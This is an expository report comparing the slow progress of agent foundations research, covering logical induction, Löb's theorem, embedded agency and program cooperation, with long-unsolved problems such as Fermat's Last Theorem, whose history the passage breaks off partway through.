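# Long-unsolved problems in mathematics and logic as a comparison for agent foundations

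## Agent foundations, and why it is compared with old problems

Agent foundations research seeks precise mathematical definitions and theorems about agents that reason, decide and pursue goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has pursued it since the 2000s, along with a few independent researchers. They hope the results will help people build safe advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the field's main questions are still open. When people argue over whether that is a poor record, they often bring up old problems in mathematics and logic, some of which stayed open for centuries. Whether the comparison is fair depends partly on what sort of question agent foundations asks.

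### A digit of pi

Suppose a reasoner knows a method for computing the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi but has not run it. One in ten seems the sensible probability that the digit is a 7, because there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour any of them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that standard probability theory does not allow that answer.

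Suppose the digit is a 7. Then that is a fact of arithmetic, and it follows from any other fact of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. Under one law of probability, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. The reasoner is certain that 1 + 1 = 2, so it must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, then by the same argument the probability must be zero. A probability of one in ten breaks the law in either case. Obeying the law in full requires already knowing every logical consequence of one's beliefs, which no real reasoner does.

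The statistician I. J. Good had noticed the difficulty by 1950. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed applying the law only once the reasoner has proved that A implies B. This removes the contradiction but doesn't settle what probability the reasoner should assign before finding the proof. For a remote digit of pi, the symmetry between the ten digits suggests an answer, but other cases have no such symmetry. Garrabrant and his co-authors write that the mathematician Yitang Zhang's proof of a bound on the gaps between prime numbers made them more inclined to believe the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two), but they could not say how much more inclined they should have been.

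Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet computed. Someone unsure how a hidden coin fell has to look at it, and Bayes' theorem governs what to believe afterwards, whereas a reasoner unsure of a mathematical fact of this kind only has to think for longer.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in MIRI's research agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, observe that an agent faces uncertainty about what follows from what it already knows whenever it works out the consequences of a plan or the effects of running a program. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of an agent that can read another program's source code and has to judge what the program will do before it can prove anything about it. Textbook models mostly avoid this problem. *Embedded Agency*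 (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates them with a video-game player who can hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what the rules of a given game entail. A real machine is part of the world it reasons about and cannot hold all of that world in its memory.

The case for settling such questions before anyone builds very capable AI rests on the limits of testing. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a machine smarter than its designers will meet situations that nobody tested and find strategies that nobody foresaw, and that its mistakes could be catastrophic. Its designers therefore need to know precisely what problem the machine is meant to solve and why this machine should solve it. People can work on the first question now because it is theoretical, but the second has to wait until such machines exist. Rice and Manheim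 (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, report that proponents like to compare going without this understanding to building a Moon rocket before anyone had invented calculus. They also found that proponents disagree about how much theory is needed. The most modest claim is that the research helps people understand some of the ways AI could fail. The most ambitious is that safety requires a theory precise enough to predict roughly how an agent of any design will behave. Soares and Fallenstein grant that in many fields the application came before the theory, but they consider that order too risky when mistakes can cost lives.

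### Three readings of slow progress

The 2014 agenda included logical uncertainty and the question of how a deterministic program should reason about what would happen if it chose an action that it will not choose. It also covered how an agent can justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and what kind of reasoning would lead an agent to accept correction from its programmers.

Twelve years later, none of these has an agreed and complete answer. Garrabrant and his co-authors described logical induction, their proposal for logical uncertainty, as a partial solution. Even the basic vocabulary is unsettled. Levine, writing in September 2026, still lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things the subject needs. Conitzer reports in the lecture slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* that a workshop in December 2025 was discussing whether agency is a good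 abstraction and, if so, what it means.

A small group of able theorists has worked on agent foundations for over a decade without solving its central problems. This record can be interpreted in three ways, so it does not necessarily mean that something has gone wrong.

The problems may be too hard for the people who have tried them, or for anyone. *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lends this some support by attributing MIRI's change of plan mainly to new evidence of how hard the technical work is. Alternatively, the approach may be wrong. The researchers could be studying the wrong mathematical objects or need experiments they are not running, and if so, another decade of the same work would achieve little. Or problems of this sort may simply take this long, in which case the record is roughly what one should have expected. Even people who know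 the work disagree widely. In the online discussion of Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, one commenter doubts that a hundred years would be enough, and another would be very pleased with the progress in a "normal scientific field with no deadline".

The practical advice differs in each case. If the problems are out of reach, researchers should work on something else. If the method is at fault, they should change it. If such problems just take a long time to solve, researchers should carry on, perhaps with more people.

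Comparing agent foundations with old problems mainly helps test the explanation that such work takes time. Ten years without a solution is a bad sign if comparable problems are usually solved within five, but it means little if they usually take a hundred. The comparison can't rule out the other two explanations, because a problem can be inherently slow to solve while the people working on it are also using the wrong method. The comparison can also be biased, since problems that were eventually solved have famous histories, while questions that people dropped because they led nowhere mostly have none.

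### Choosing a reference class

The comparison depends on which old problems count as comparable. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory behind this kind of forecasting. They had found that people who plan from the details of their own project tend to underestimate how long it will take. Looking at how similar projects went helps correct this.

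Every case belongs to many classes at once. To estimate the chance that an aircraft will crash, a person can count crashes among all aircraft, those of the same make, or those of the same airline, and will get three different numbers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

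Two sets of mathematical conjectures show how much the choice can matter. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied the time between the statement of a conjecture and its proof, and allowed for conjectures that were still open. Their data were consistent with a constant chance of about 1 percent a year that an open conjecture gets a proof, which makes the average wait 100 years. Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, list conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The four earliest proofs on the list are these:

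| Conjecture | Stated | Proved | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnside | 1902 | 1962 | 60 |
| Heawood | 1890 | 1968 | 78 |
| Adams | 1963 | 1971 | 8 |
| Weil | 1949 | 1973 | 24 |

The average here is 42.5 years.

One question in the 2014 agenda is what initial probabilities a reasoner with limited computing power should give to the sentences of logic. Someone guessing in 2014 when it would be answered could have estimated about 2114 from Hisano and Sornette's rate, or about 2056 from the four conjectures in the table. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1 percent a year, 89 percent of problems are still open after twelve years, compared with three of the four in the table, so a twelve-year wait is less surprising by their rate.

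Much of the gap comes from how the sets were put together. A list of proved conjectures leaves out those still open, so it misses the longest waits. Four cases are also very few. Hisano and Sornette acknowledge that the larger set has weaknesses too. The number of mathematicians has grown enormously, so far less mathematical work was done in 1700 than in 2000, and they conclude that the data are too scarce and the process too changeable for a meaningful forecast.

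Restricting the comparison to questions in logic, or to questions that a dozen people worked on, makes the past cases more like agent foundations but leaves fewer of them to count. Researchers in the field have also looked outside pure mathematics. In a published conversation, Alex Altair and Elizabeth consider what agent foundations might learn from how chaos theory became an established subject.

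### Conjectures and definitions

Both of those sets contain only conjectures, which may matter more than their size. A conjecture is a problem stated so precisely that it is clear what would count as a correct answer before anyone finds one. A trivial example of a question this precise is "Is the 87,653rd digit of pi a 7?"

The question of what probability a reasoner should give to that digit before computing it is instead a problem of definition, whose main difficulty is finding the right concept or axioms. Garrabrant and his co-authors say that a major obstacle in the study of logical uncertainty is that "it's not clear what ...". In the meantime, researchers list properties that a good answer ought to have. For instance, the probabilities should be computable, and they should avoid extremes where there is no proof. Such a list can be impossible to satisfy. Marcus Hutter and colleagues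 defined an assignment of probabilities with several attractive properties, and in 2013 Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no program can even approximate it.

Soares and Fallenstein give an older example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play the game, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no position on a chessboard dictates the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations, working back from the end of the game. No computer can carry out the full search, but programmers now had a definition of what a chess program should approximate and could ask how well a given shortcut did so. Faster machinery would not have given Poe that definition.

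The two kinds of problem often appear together. Levine's survey includes an open question about Löb's theorem, a result on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. The question is how long the shortest proof of the theorem's conclusion can be, given a proof of its hypothesis with a certain number of symbols. This is as precise as any conjecture, but the value of an answer for agent foundations depends on whether the definitions around it are right. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes that he and his colleagues are still working out which mathematical objects to use. He compares the work to the early theory of computation, a comparison that other researchers dispute.

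### Three measures

Three measures make such different cases comparable. The total wait is the number of years from the first statement of a problem to an accepted solution. The final effort is the number of years the solvers spent on the attempt that succeeded. The missing tool is a concept or theorem that the solution needed but that did not exist when the problem was posed.

People usually quote the total time a problem has been open, but this figure is easy to misuse. It includes years when nobody was working on the problem, and it depends on a starting date, which conjectures usually have but problems of definition often lack. Logical uncertainty has been open for 12 years counting from MIRI's agenda, 76 counting from Good, and roughly three centuries counting from Bernoulli, to whom *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues,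 2017) traces its study. The end date can be just as vague, since a definition counts as a solution only when people come to accept it.

The final effort understates the work a solution required, because it leaves out everything the solvers inherited. Whether a tool was missing helps explain the gap between the final effort and the total wait. If a problem couldn't be solved without an idea from another branch of mathematics that didn't exist yet, a long wait is weak evidence about the ability of the people who tried earlier, and a larger team might not have shortened it much. If every tool was already available, the wait more likely reflects neglect or the difficulty of the problem itself.

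This report applies this measure to Fermat's Last Theorem, the axioms of probability, the definition of computability that came out of Hilbert's programme, the P versus NP question, and the old problems that mathematicians and AI systems settled in 2026.

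## What agent foundations has achieved since 2000

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute began working on how to make such AI safe. MIRI's own history says that from about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities interested in catastrophic risks and in better reasoning. Although one can date the field from 2000 or 2003, agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for only about four years, from 2013 until 2017, when MIRI moved its main effort to more engineering-heavy research.

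Scott Garrabrant, lead author of *Logical Induction*, divides the research into three periods, which he associates with Yudkowsky (2001 to 2013), Benya Fallenstein (2014 to 2016) and himself (since 2017). The people changed almost completely between periods, but he thinks they were all trying to understand agents in general, whatever the agents are made of. He has estimated that MIRI averaged about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over the decade to 2021.

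### Trusting a successor

An AI system that can build its own replacement needs a reason to expect the replacement to behave well. It can't check every future decision in advance, because a replacement worth building will find actions the original would have missed, so it has to trust the replacement's reasoning in general. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed why such trust is hard for an agent that acts only on what it can prove.

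Suppose the original agent reasons in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and takes an action only if it can prove the action safe. It designs a successor with the same rule and axioms. The original knows that the successor will act only on a proof of safety. To approve the design, it must also prove that if Peano arithmetic proves an action safe, then the action is safe.

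Löb's theorem rules out that step in general. As Levine states the theorem, if Peano arithmetic proves that a sentence is true if it is provable in Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic also proves the sentence itself. The original can therefore take the step for a particular action only if it could have proved that action safe without trusting the successor. If Peano arithmetic allowed the step for every sentence, including 0 = 1, it would prove that 0 = 1. The original can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms, but then each generation has weaker axioms than the one before.

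Löb's theorem can also be used to show that programs can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano, Fallenstein and others studied a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's code. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on a proof about the other. Peano arithmetic can prove that if the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" has a proof, then the sentence is true, because both programs will find the proof and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, the sentence therefore has a proof, so both cooperate. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as Peano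 arithmetic proves only true things about what the programs do.

Real AI systems look nothing like theorem provers. Garrabrant says researchers spent years on theorem-prover models because these were systems they could prove something about.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues answered the 2014 agenda's question about logical uncertainty with a test that any sequence of probabilities either passes or fails.

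"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices. A share in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 10 percent has to buy and sell shares at 10 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices each day, while a slow process releases theorems. By day n, for example, the process might have released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

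A trader is a strategy for deciding each day what to buy and sell, given the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the number of steps needed to work out the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Many sentences will never have a proof or a disproof, so their shares never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited, across all days and all these assignments. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

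Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the theorem is released on day 10. The trader's largest possible loss is $4.50, on day 9, when the shares could still be worthless given the theorems released so far. From day 10 every share is worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader has paid $500 for shares worth $1,000, and the profit keeps growing, so these prices fail the test.

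Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. For example, there may be a proof that at least one of two sentences is true, but no proof of either one. Ten shares in the first at 20 cents and ten in the second at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10. A trader who could keep buying at those prices would exploit the market.

This criterion implies most of the properties that earlier authors had wanted in a good reasoner. To prove each one, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying a share at 40 and selling it at 60, so prices must settle down. In the limit, they obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program generates a list of theorems, the prices of those theorems approach $1 in step with the list, even when the proofs take far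 longer to find. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n, a sensible answer that standard probability theory forbids.

Sentences about the market itself need one extra condition. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders profit by buying it below 50 cents, where it is true, and by selling it at 50 cents or more, where it is false. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, there would be no price at which they stopped trading. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who goes from buying to selling does neither at some price in between. With this condition, they also prove that a reasoner who meets the criterion trusts its own future probabilities while avoiding the usual paradoxes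 of self-reference.

The paper includes an algorithm that passes the test. Each day, it adds one more trader to a combined fund from a list of all efficiently computable traders. Each trader gets a limited budget, and those further down the list get less weight. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the fund can make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. If any single trader could exploit the market, the fund could too, so no trader can.

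The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, because it has to work through strategies of every kind, check huge numbers of possible truth assignments, and find its prices by brute force. No program can even compute how long one must wait for a good answer. Suppose a program could give deadlines for every provable sentence: a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, another for 99.9 cents, and so on. The price of a sentence with no proof settles below $1, so it would eventually miss a deadline. One could then find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time. Logicians have known since 1936 that no program can decide this for every sentence.

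Garrabrant and colleagues list four open problems, one of which is efficiency. Another is that nobody can direct the algorithm's effort towards a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. A third is to explain why old evidence can support a new theory. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's theory explained it, but it still counted in the theory's favour. Solving this problem requires an account of how a reasoner invents new theories, but the algorithm only tries every pattern in turn.

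The fourth problem is how to reason about logically impossible situations. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Now that the theorem has been proved, assuming it is false lets one derive any statement, including 1 = 2. The same problem arises when a program chooses between three actions. Its code determines which one it takes, so the other two are logically impossible, yet it has to compare all three.

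This partial solution came 66 years after I. J. Good's work in 1950 and two years after MIRI's agenda. There was no obvious missing tool. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used sure-loss bets to justify the laws of probability in the 1930s. Ray Solomonoff had combined all computable predictors into one in 1964, and other researchers had used a betting market as a learning algorithm in 2012. Garrabrant and his co-authors mainly added a definition that counts only bettors with limited computing time.

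### Agents inside the world

After 2016 the emphasis moved to agents that are part of the world they reason about. *Embedded Agency*, which Abram Demski and Garrabrant first published online in 2018, brings together problems that are hidden when an agent is treated as separate from its environment, as it is in textbooks. An embedded agent is too small to model its world exactly. It may also need to build successors, and some of its parts may end up pursuing different goals from the whole.

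One of their examples shows that an embedded agent can choose badly even when its reasoning contains no error. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it knows its own source code. It looks for proofs about what it would gain from each choice, and takes the note with the higher proved gain. Suppose it finds a proof that taking the $5 gives $5 and taking the $10 gives nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes the statement about the $10 true, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. The agent's axioms are enough to prove that if this pair of statements is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem the pair is therefore provable, and an agent that finds this proof first takes the $5. The agent needs some other meaning for "if I took the $10", and there is no agreed definition of one.

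In 2021 Garrabrant introduced finite factored sets, a way to infer the order of events from statistics. A factored set describes every possible outcome by a unique combination of independent factors, much as a row and a column pick out one square of a chessboard. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that fixes its value. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. Garrabrant proved that the histories of two variables share no factor exactly when the variables are statistically independent under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

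This can reveal an order that the usual methods miss. Let X and Y be two correlated bits. The correlation doesn't show which came first. Define a third bit, Z, that records whether X and Y are equal, and suppose X is independent of Z in the data. If this is no coincidence, the histories of X and Z share no factors. But Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history must appear in the history of Y or of Z. None of them are in Z's history, so they are all in Y's, which means X came before Y. The standard approach, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, starts from a fixed list of variables, so it includes Z only if someone has put it on the list.

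### Why MIRI changed course

In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's head, wrote that the engineering-heavy research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI went on supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale while it looked for better plans.

In 2023, MIRI decided to prioritize policy and public communication over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) attributes the change to growing pessimism that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time, and to more hope for international agreements to halt frontier AI. MIRI's strategy update adds that some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected, and that the public and policymakers took warnings of extinction more seriously than expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for artificial general intelligence was nine years away. One contributor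 to the update dissented, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater strength over the longer term and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators.

The change ended MIRI's own agent foundations team. Demski reported the team's elimination in August 2024 in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024). At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) described progress as far too slow to prevent disaster. That judgement measures progress against the speed of AI development. A field could be too slow by that measure while moving at a normal speed for mathematics, so MIRI's decision is little evidence of whether its researchers had chosen the wrong questions.

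### Work in 2025 and 2026

Research continued outside MIRI. In her learning-theoretic programme, Vanessa Kosoy looks for guarantees about agents that learn, including agents with no hypothesis complex enough to describe the world exactly. In the approach she developed with Alexander Appel, an agent can hold a hypothesis that specifies only some features of the world, and it plans for the worst case among the possibilities that the hypothesis leaves open.

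John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two agents must share concepts. The question matters for safety because people can only give a machine a goal in terms of concepts it also has. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two long series, either series alone reveals the bias, and once the bias is known, one series carries no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden quantity with both properties a "natural latent".

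If two agents each describe the same two data series with a natural latent, their latents must be equivalent. In the exact case, the first agent's latent can be calculated from either series, and the two series are independent given the second agent's latent. Given the second latent, the first must therefore take the same value when calculated from either of two independent series, which is possible only if the second latent already determines it. The same argument works in the other direction. Levine notes that the conditions also tolerate approximation, which any real use would need.

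Some of the newer results come from people who never worked at MIRI. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent's choices reveal its model of the world if the agent keeps choosing well when conditions change. Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments, where a hidden factor determines which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of that factor and notes where the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent expects the two treatments to do equally well, which gives an equation for its beliefs about them. Repeating this for other factors recovers the whole causal model, exactly if the agent always chooses perfectly and approximately if it nearly does. The experimenter must already know the agent's goals, because without further assumptions the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals.

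*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) settled what happens when DupocBot and CupodBot, two programs that read each other's code, meet. Andrew Critch and his co-authors had left this problem open. DupocBot is a version of FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs it can search, and it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

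The solution uses the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns either program into the other. If DupocBot found a proof that CupodBot cooperates, making this swap throughout the proof would give an equally long proof that DupocBot defects. But DupocBot cooperates when it finds its proof, so the second proof would have a false conclusion, which a sound proof system doesn't allow. DupocBot therefore finds no proof and defects. By the same argument, CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects, so it cooperates even though DupocBot does defect.

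Duclaux and colleagues used generative AI tools and checked their results in Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof written in its formal language. According to Levine, an automated pipeline writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Critch and his co-authors had asked for the outcome of one particular match, so it was clear what would count as an answer.

New organisations are putting far more money into the theory of AI safety, though agent foundations is at most a small part of their plans. The largest is Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. It lists agent foundations among its areas of interest. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The organisation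 hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

Resolution's first large piece of machine-checked mathematics was a Lean version of resolution of singularities, a theorem about smoothing out sharp points in geometric shapes that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that one researcher directed AI agents to produce it in about a week. The agents followed a 112-page plan based on the existing literature and wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution wants the theorem for its work on how neural networks learn, so this isn't an agent foundations result, but it does show that long proofs have become cheap to check once people have settled the definitions. Resolution says that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models don't have the best human researchers' judgement about what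 to prove.

Two neighbouring institutes have related aims. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The founders of the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) turned vague ideas of security in cryptography into exact definitions, and the institute hopes to do the same for AI safety.

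### What remains unsolved

MIRI's agenda, the papers on logical induction and embedded agency, and Levine's survey describe many of the same remaining problems in different terms.

| Problem | Partial results | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for unproved sentences | Logical induction | An efficient method that can concentrate on a chosen question |
| Comparing actions when one's own code settles the choice | Proof-based models of decision | An agreed meaning for "if I did something else" |
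| Trusting a more capable successor | Successors with weaker axioms; self-trust in logical induction | A general account that avoids the obstacle from Löb's theorem |
| Modelling a world that contains the agent | Finite factored sets; natural latents | A practical way for an agent to build such a model |
| Goals and beliefs | Extraction of beliefs when the goal is known | Definitions that allow people to measure both in a real system |
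| Accepting correction from programmers | Informal lists of requirements | A design that provably meets them |
| Cooperation between programs | FairBot and its machine-checked relatives | The length of proof that cooperation requires |

Only the last row lists something a mathematician could start calculating today. Levine's survey contains other questions of this kind, such as how many experiments it takes to recover an agent's beliefs when each experiment shows only one of its choices. For most rows, researchers would first have to agree on what they are trying to prove.

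## Fermat's Last Theorem, 1637 to 1995

The meaning of Fermat's Last Theorem was clear from the start. Around 1637 the French lawyer Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. For n = 2 there are many solutions, such as 3² + 4² = 5². Fermat added that he had a marvellous proof, but that the margin was too narrow for it. Nobody has found this proof, and mathematicians now believe he was mistaken in thinking he had one.

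Fermat's Last Theorem is about as precise as a problem can get. Four numbers would be enough to refute it, and anyone who can multiply could check them. A proof is harder to check, but experts always knew what it had to establish, so they could reject the wrong ones. In its account of the problem, the AI company Anthropic counts 621 incorrect attempts in the first year after a prize of 100,000 gold marks was offered in 1908.

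### One exponent at a time

A solution for exponent 15 would also give one for exponent 5, because a¹⁵ = (a³)⁵. Every whole number above 2 is divisible by 4 or by an odd prime, so it is enough to prove the theorem for 4 and for each odd prime.

Fermat proved the case of exponent 4 by a method he called infinite descent. He assumed that a solution existed and used it to construct a smaller one. Repeating the construction would give smaller and smaller solutions forever, which is impossible with positive whole numbers. Leonhard Euler wrote a proof for exponent 3 in the eighteenth century. Proofs for exponents 5 and 7 followed in 1825 and 1839, each with its own argument.

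In the early nineteenth century, Sophie Germain found the first result that covered many exponents at once. One example is exponent 5, since 2 × 5 + 1 = 11 is also prime. A fifth power leaves remainder 0, 1 or 10 when divided by 11. If a⁵ + b⁵ = c⁵ and 11 divides neither a nor b, then a⁵ + b⁵ leaves remainder 0, 2 or 9. Of these, only 0 is possible for c⁵, so 11 must divide c. So in any solution, 11 divides at least one of a, b and c. Germain used this to show that 5 must also divide one of them. Her argument works for every odd prime p for which 2p + 1 is also prime, but it doesn't rule out solutions in which p divides one of the numbers.

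In 1847 Gabriel Lamé told the French Academy that he was close to a full proof. He wanted to split aᵖ + bᵖ into p factors in a larger number system that includes complex numbers whose pth power is 1. If two positive whole numbers have no common factor and their product is a square, both are squares. Lamé hoped to show by a similar argument that each of his factors was essentially a pth power, and then to use descent.

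The argument about squares works because a whole number splits into primes in only one way. Larger number systems can lack this property. If one allows the square root of −5, for example, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. Ernst Kummer had already written a paper on this difficulty. He then measured how badly unique factorization fails in each of Lamé's systems with a whole number, now called the class number, which is 1 when factorization is unique. A prime p that does not divide the class number is called "regular", and Kummer could repair the proof for those exponents. This settled every prime exponent below 100 except 37, 59 and 67. His study of the new number systems grew into algebraic number theory, which now extends well beyond Fermat's Last Theorem.

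Later mathematicians found tests for the irregular primes that a computer could run one exponent at a time, and by 1993 they had confirmed the theorem for every exponent up to four million. This brought a general proof no nearer, because infinitely many primes remained and the fact that one prime passes the test gives no reason why the next should. Andrew Wiles, who eventually proved the theorem, said in *Interview with Abel Laureate Sir Andrew Wiles* (Raussen, 2016) that people kept refining the old methods but the refinements did not seem to be converging on a solution.

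Most professional mathematicians avoided the problem. According to Simon Singh's website, David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the early twentieth century, said he would need three years of intensive study before he could begin, and he did not want to spend them on a probable failure.

### The missing tool

The proof used elliptic curves, which nobody had developed with Fermat's equation in mind. An elliptic curve has an equation that sets y² equal to a cubic expression in x, and it has no sharp points and does not cross itself. The left side may also include a term in y, since a change of variable removes it. Solutions in fractions can be very hard to find. It is easier to choose a prime p, let x and y each run from 0 to p − 1, and count the pairs for which both sides leave the same remainder when divided by p.

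Ribet (1995), in *Galois Representations and Modular Forms*, gives the example y² + y = x³ − x². He compares its counts with an infinite product that seems to have nothing to do with them:

q × (1 − q)²(1 − q²)²(1 − q³)² … × (1 − q¹¹)²(1 − q²²)²(1 − q³³)² …

Multiplying this out gives q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ and so on.

| Prime p | Pairs that solve the equation | p minus the number of pairs | Coefficient of qᵖ |
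|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

The last two columns agree at every prime other than 11, where the curve degenerates.

The product is a modular form, which is a function of a complex variable that changes by a simple rule under an infinite family of symmetries. Its level is a whole number that determines which symmetries count, and its weight determines how the function rescales under them. The proof uses cusp forms of weight 2, where a cusp form is a modular form that vanishes at certain boundary points. Very few functions meet these conditions. Levels 1 to 10 have none except the zero function, and level 11 has only the product above and its multiples.

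In the 1950s and 1960s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura developed the conjecture that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular, meaning that its counts match the coefficients of such a form. The form's level should equal the curve's conductor, a product of powers of the primes at which the curve degenerates. The conjecture became widely known only in 1967, when André Weil published it as an exercise for the interested reader.

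Gerhard Frey connected it to Fermat in an unpublished manuscript of 1985. Suppose that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5, where a, b and c have no common factor. Frey considered the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, aᵖ or −bᵖ. The distances between these three points are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ, all perfect pth powers. Apart from a power of 2, the curve's discriminant is the product of the squares of these distances, (abc)²ᵖ. The conductor, after some rearrangement of a, b and c, contains each prime factor of abc only once. Frey suspected that a curve with such a huge and regular discriminant could not be modular.

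Jean-Pierre Serre worked out what was needed to confirm this. Mathematicians at first expected the missing step to be easy and nicknamed it "conjecture epsilon", after their symbol for a small quantity. Kenneth Ribet proved it in the summer of 1986.

His argument supposes that the Frey curve is modular. A cusp form of weight 2 then matches it, and the form's level is the product of the primes that divide abc. Ribet looked only at the remainders that the form's coefficients leave on division by p. He proved that one can drop an odd prime from the level if the number of times it divides the discriminant is a multiple of p. Some other form at the lower level then has coefficients with the same remainders, with at most a few exceptions. Every odd prime factor of the Frey curve's discriminant meets this condition. Dropping them one after another would leave a cusp form of weight 2 and level 2,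 but no such form exists, so the Frey curve cannot be modular.

If every elliptic curve is modular, no Frey curve exists and Fermat's equation has no solution. Because the Frey curve is semistable, meaning that no prime divides its conductor more than once, it is enough to prove that semistable elliptic curves are modular.

Wiles told Raussen that mathematicians could have left Fermat's problem aside almost forever, but that the modularity conjecture was a roadblock in the middle of modern mathematics. According to the Abel Prize (2016) citation for Wiles, mathematicians widely believed the conjecture to be "completely inaccessible".

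### Wiles's eight years

Wiles had wanted to prove the theorem since he was ten, and by 1986 he had specialized in both elliptic curves and modular forms. He began work late that summer, as soon as he learned of Ribet's result. According to the Abel Prize (2016) biography, he worked alone because he feared that attention would distract him, and he confided only in his wife.

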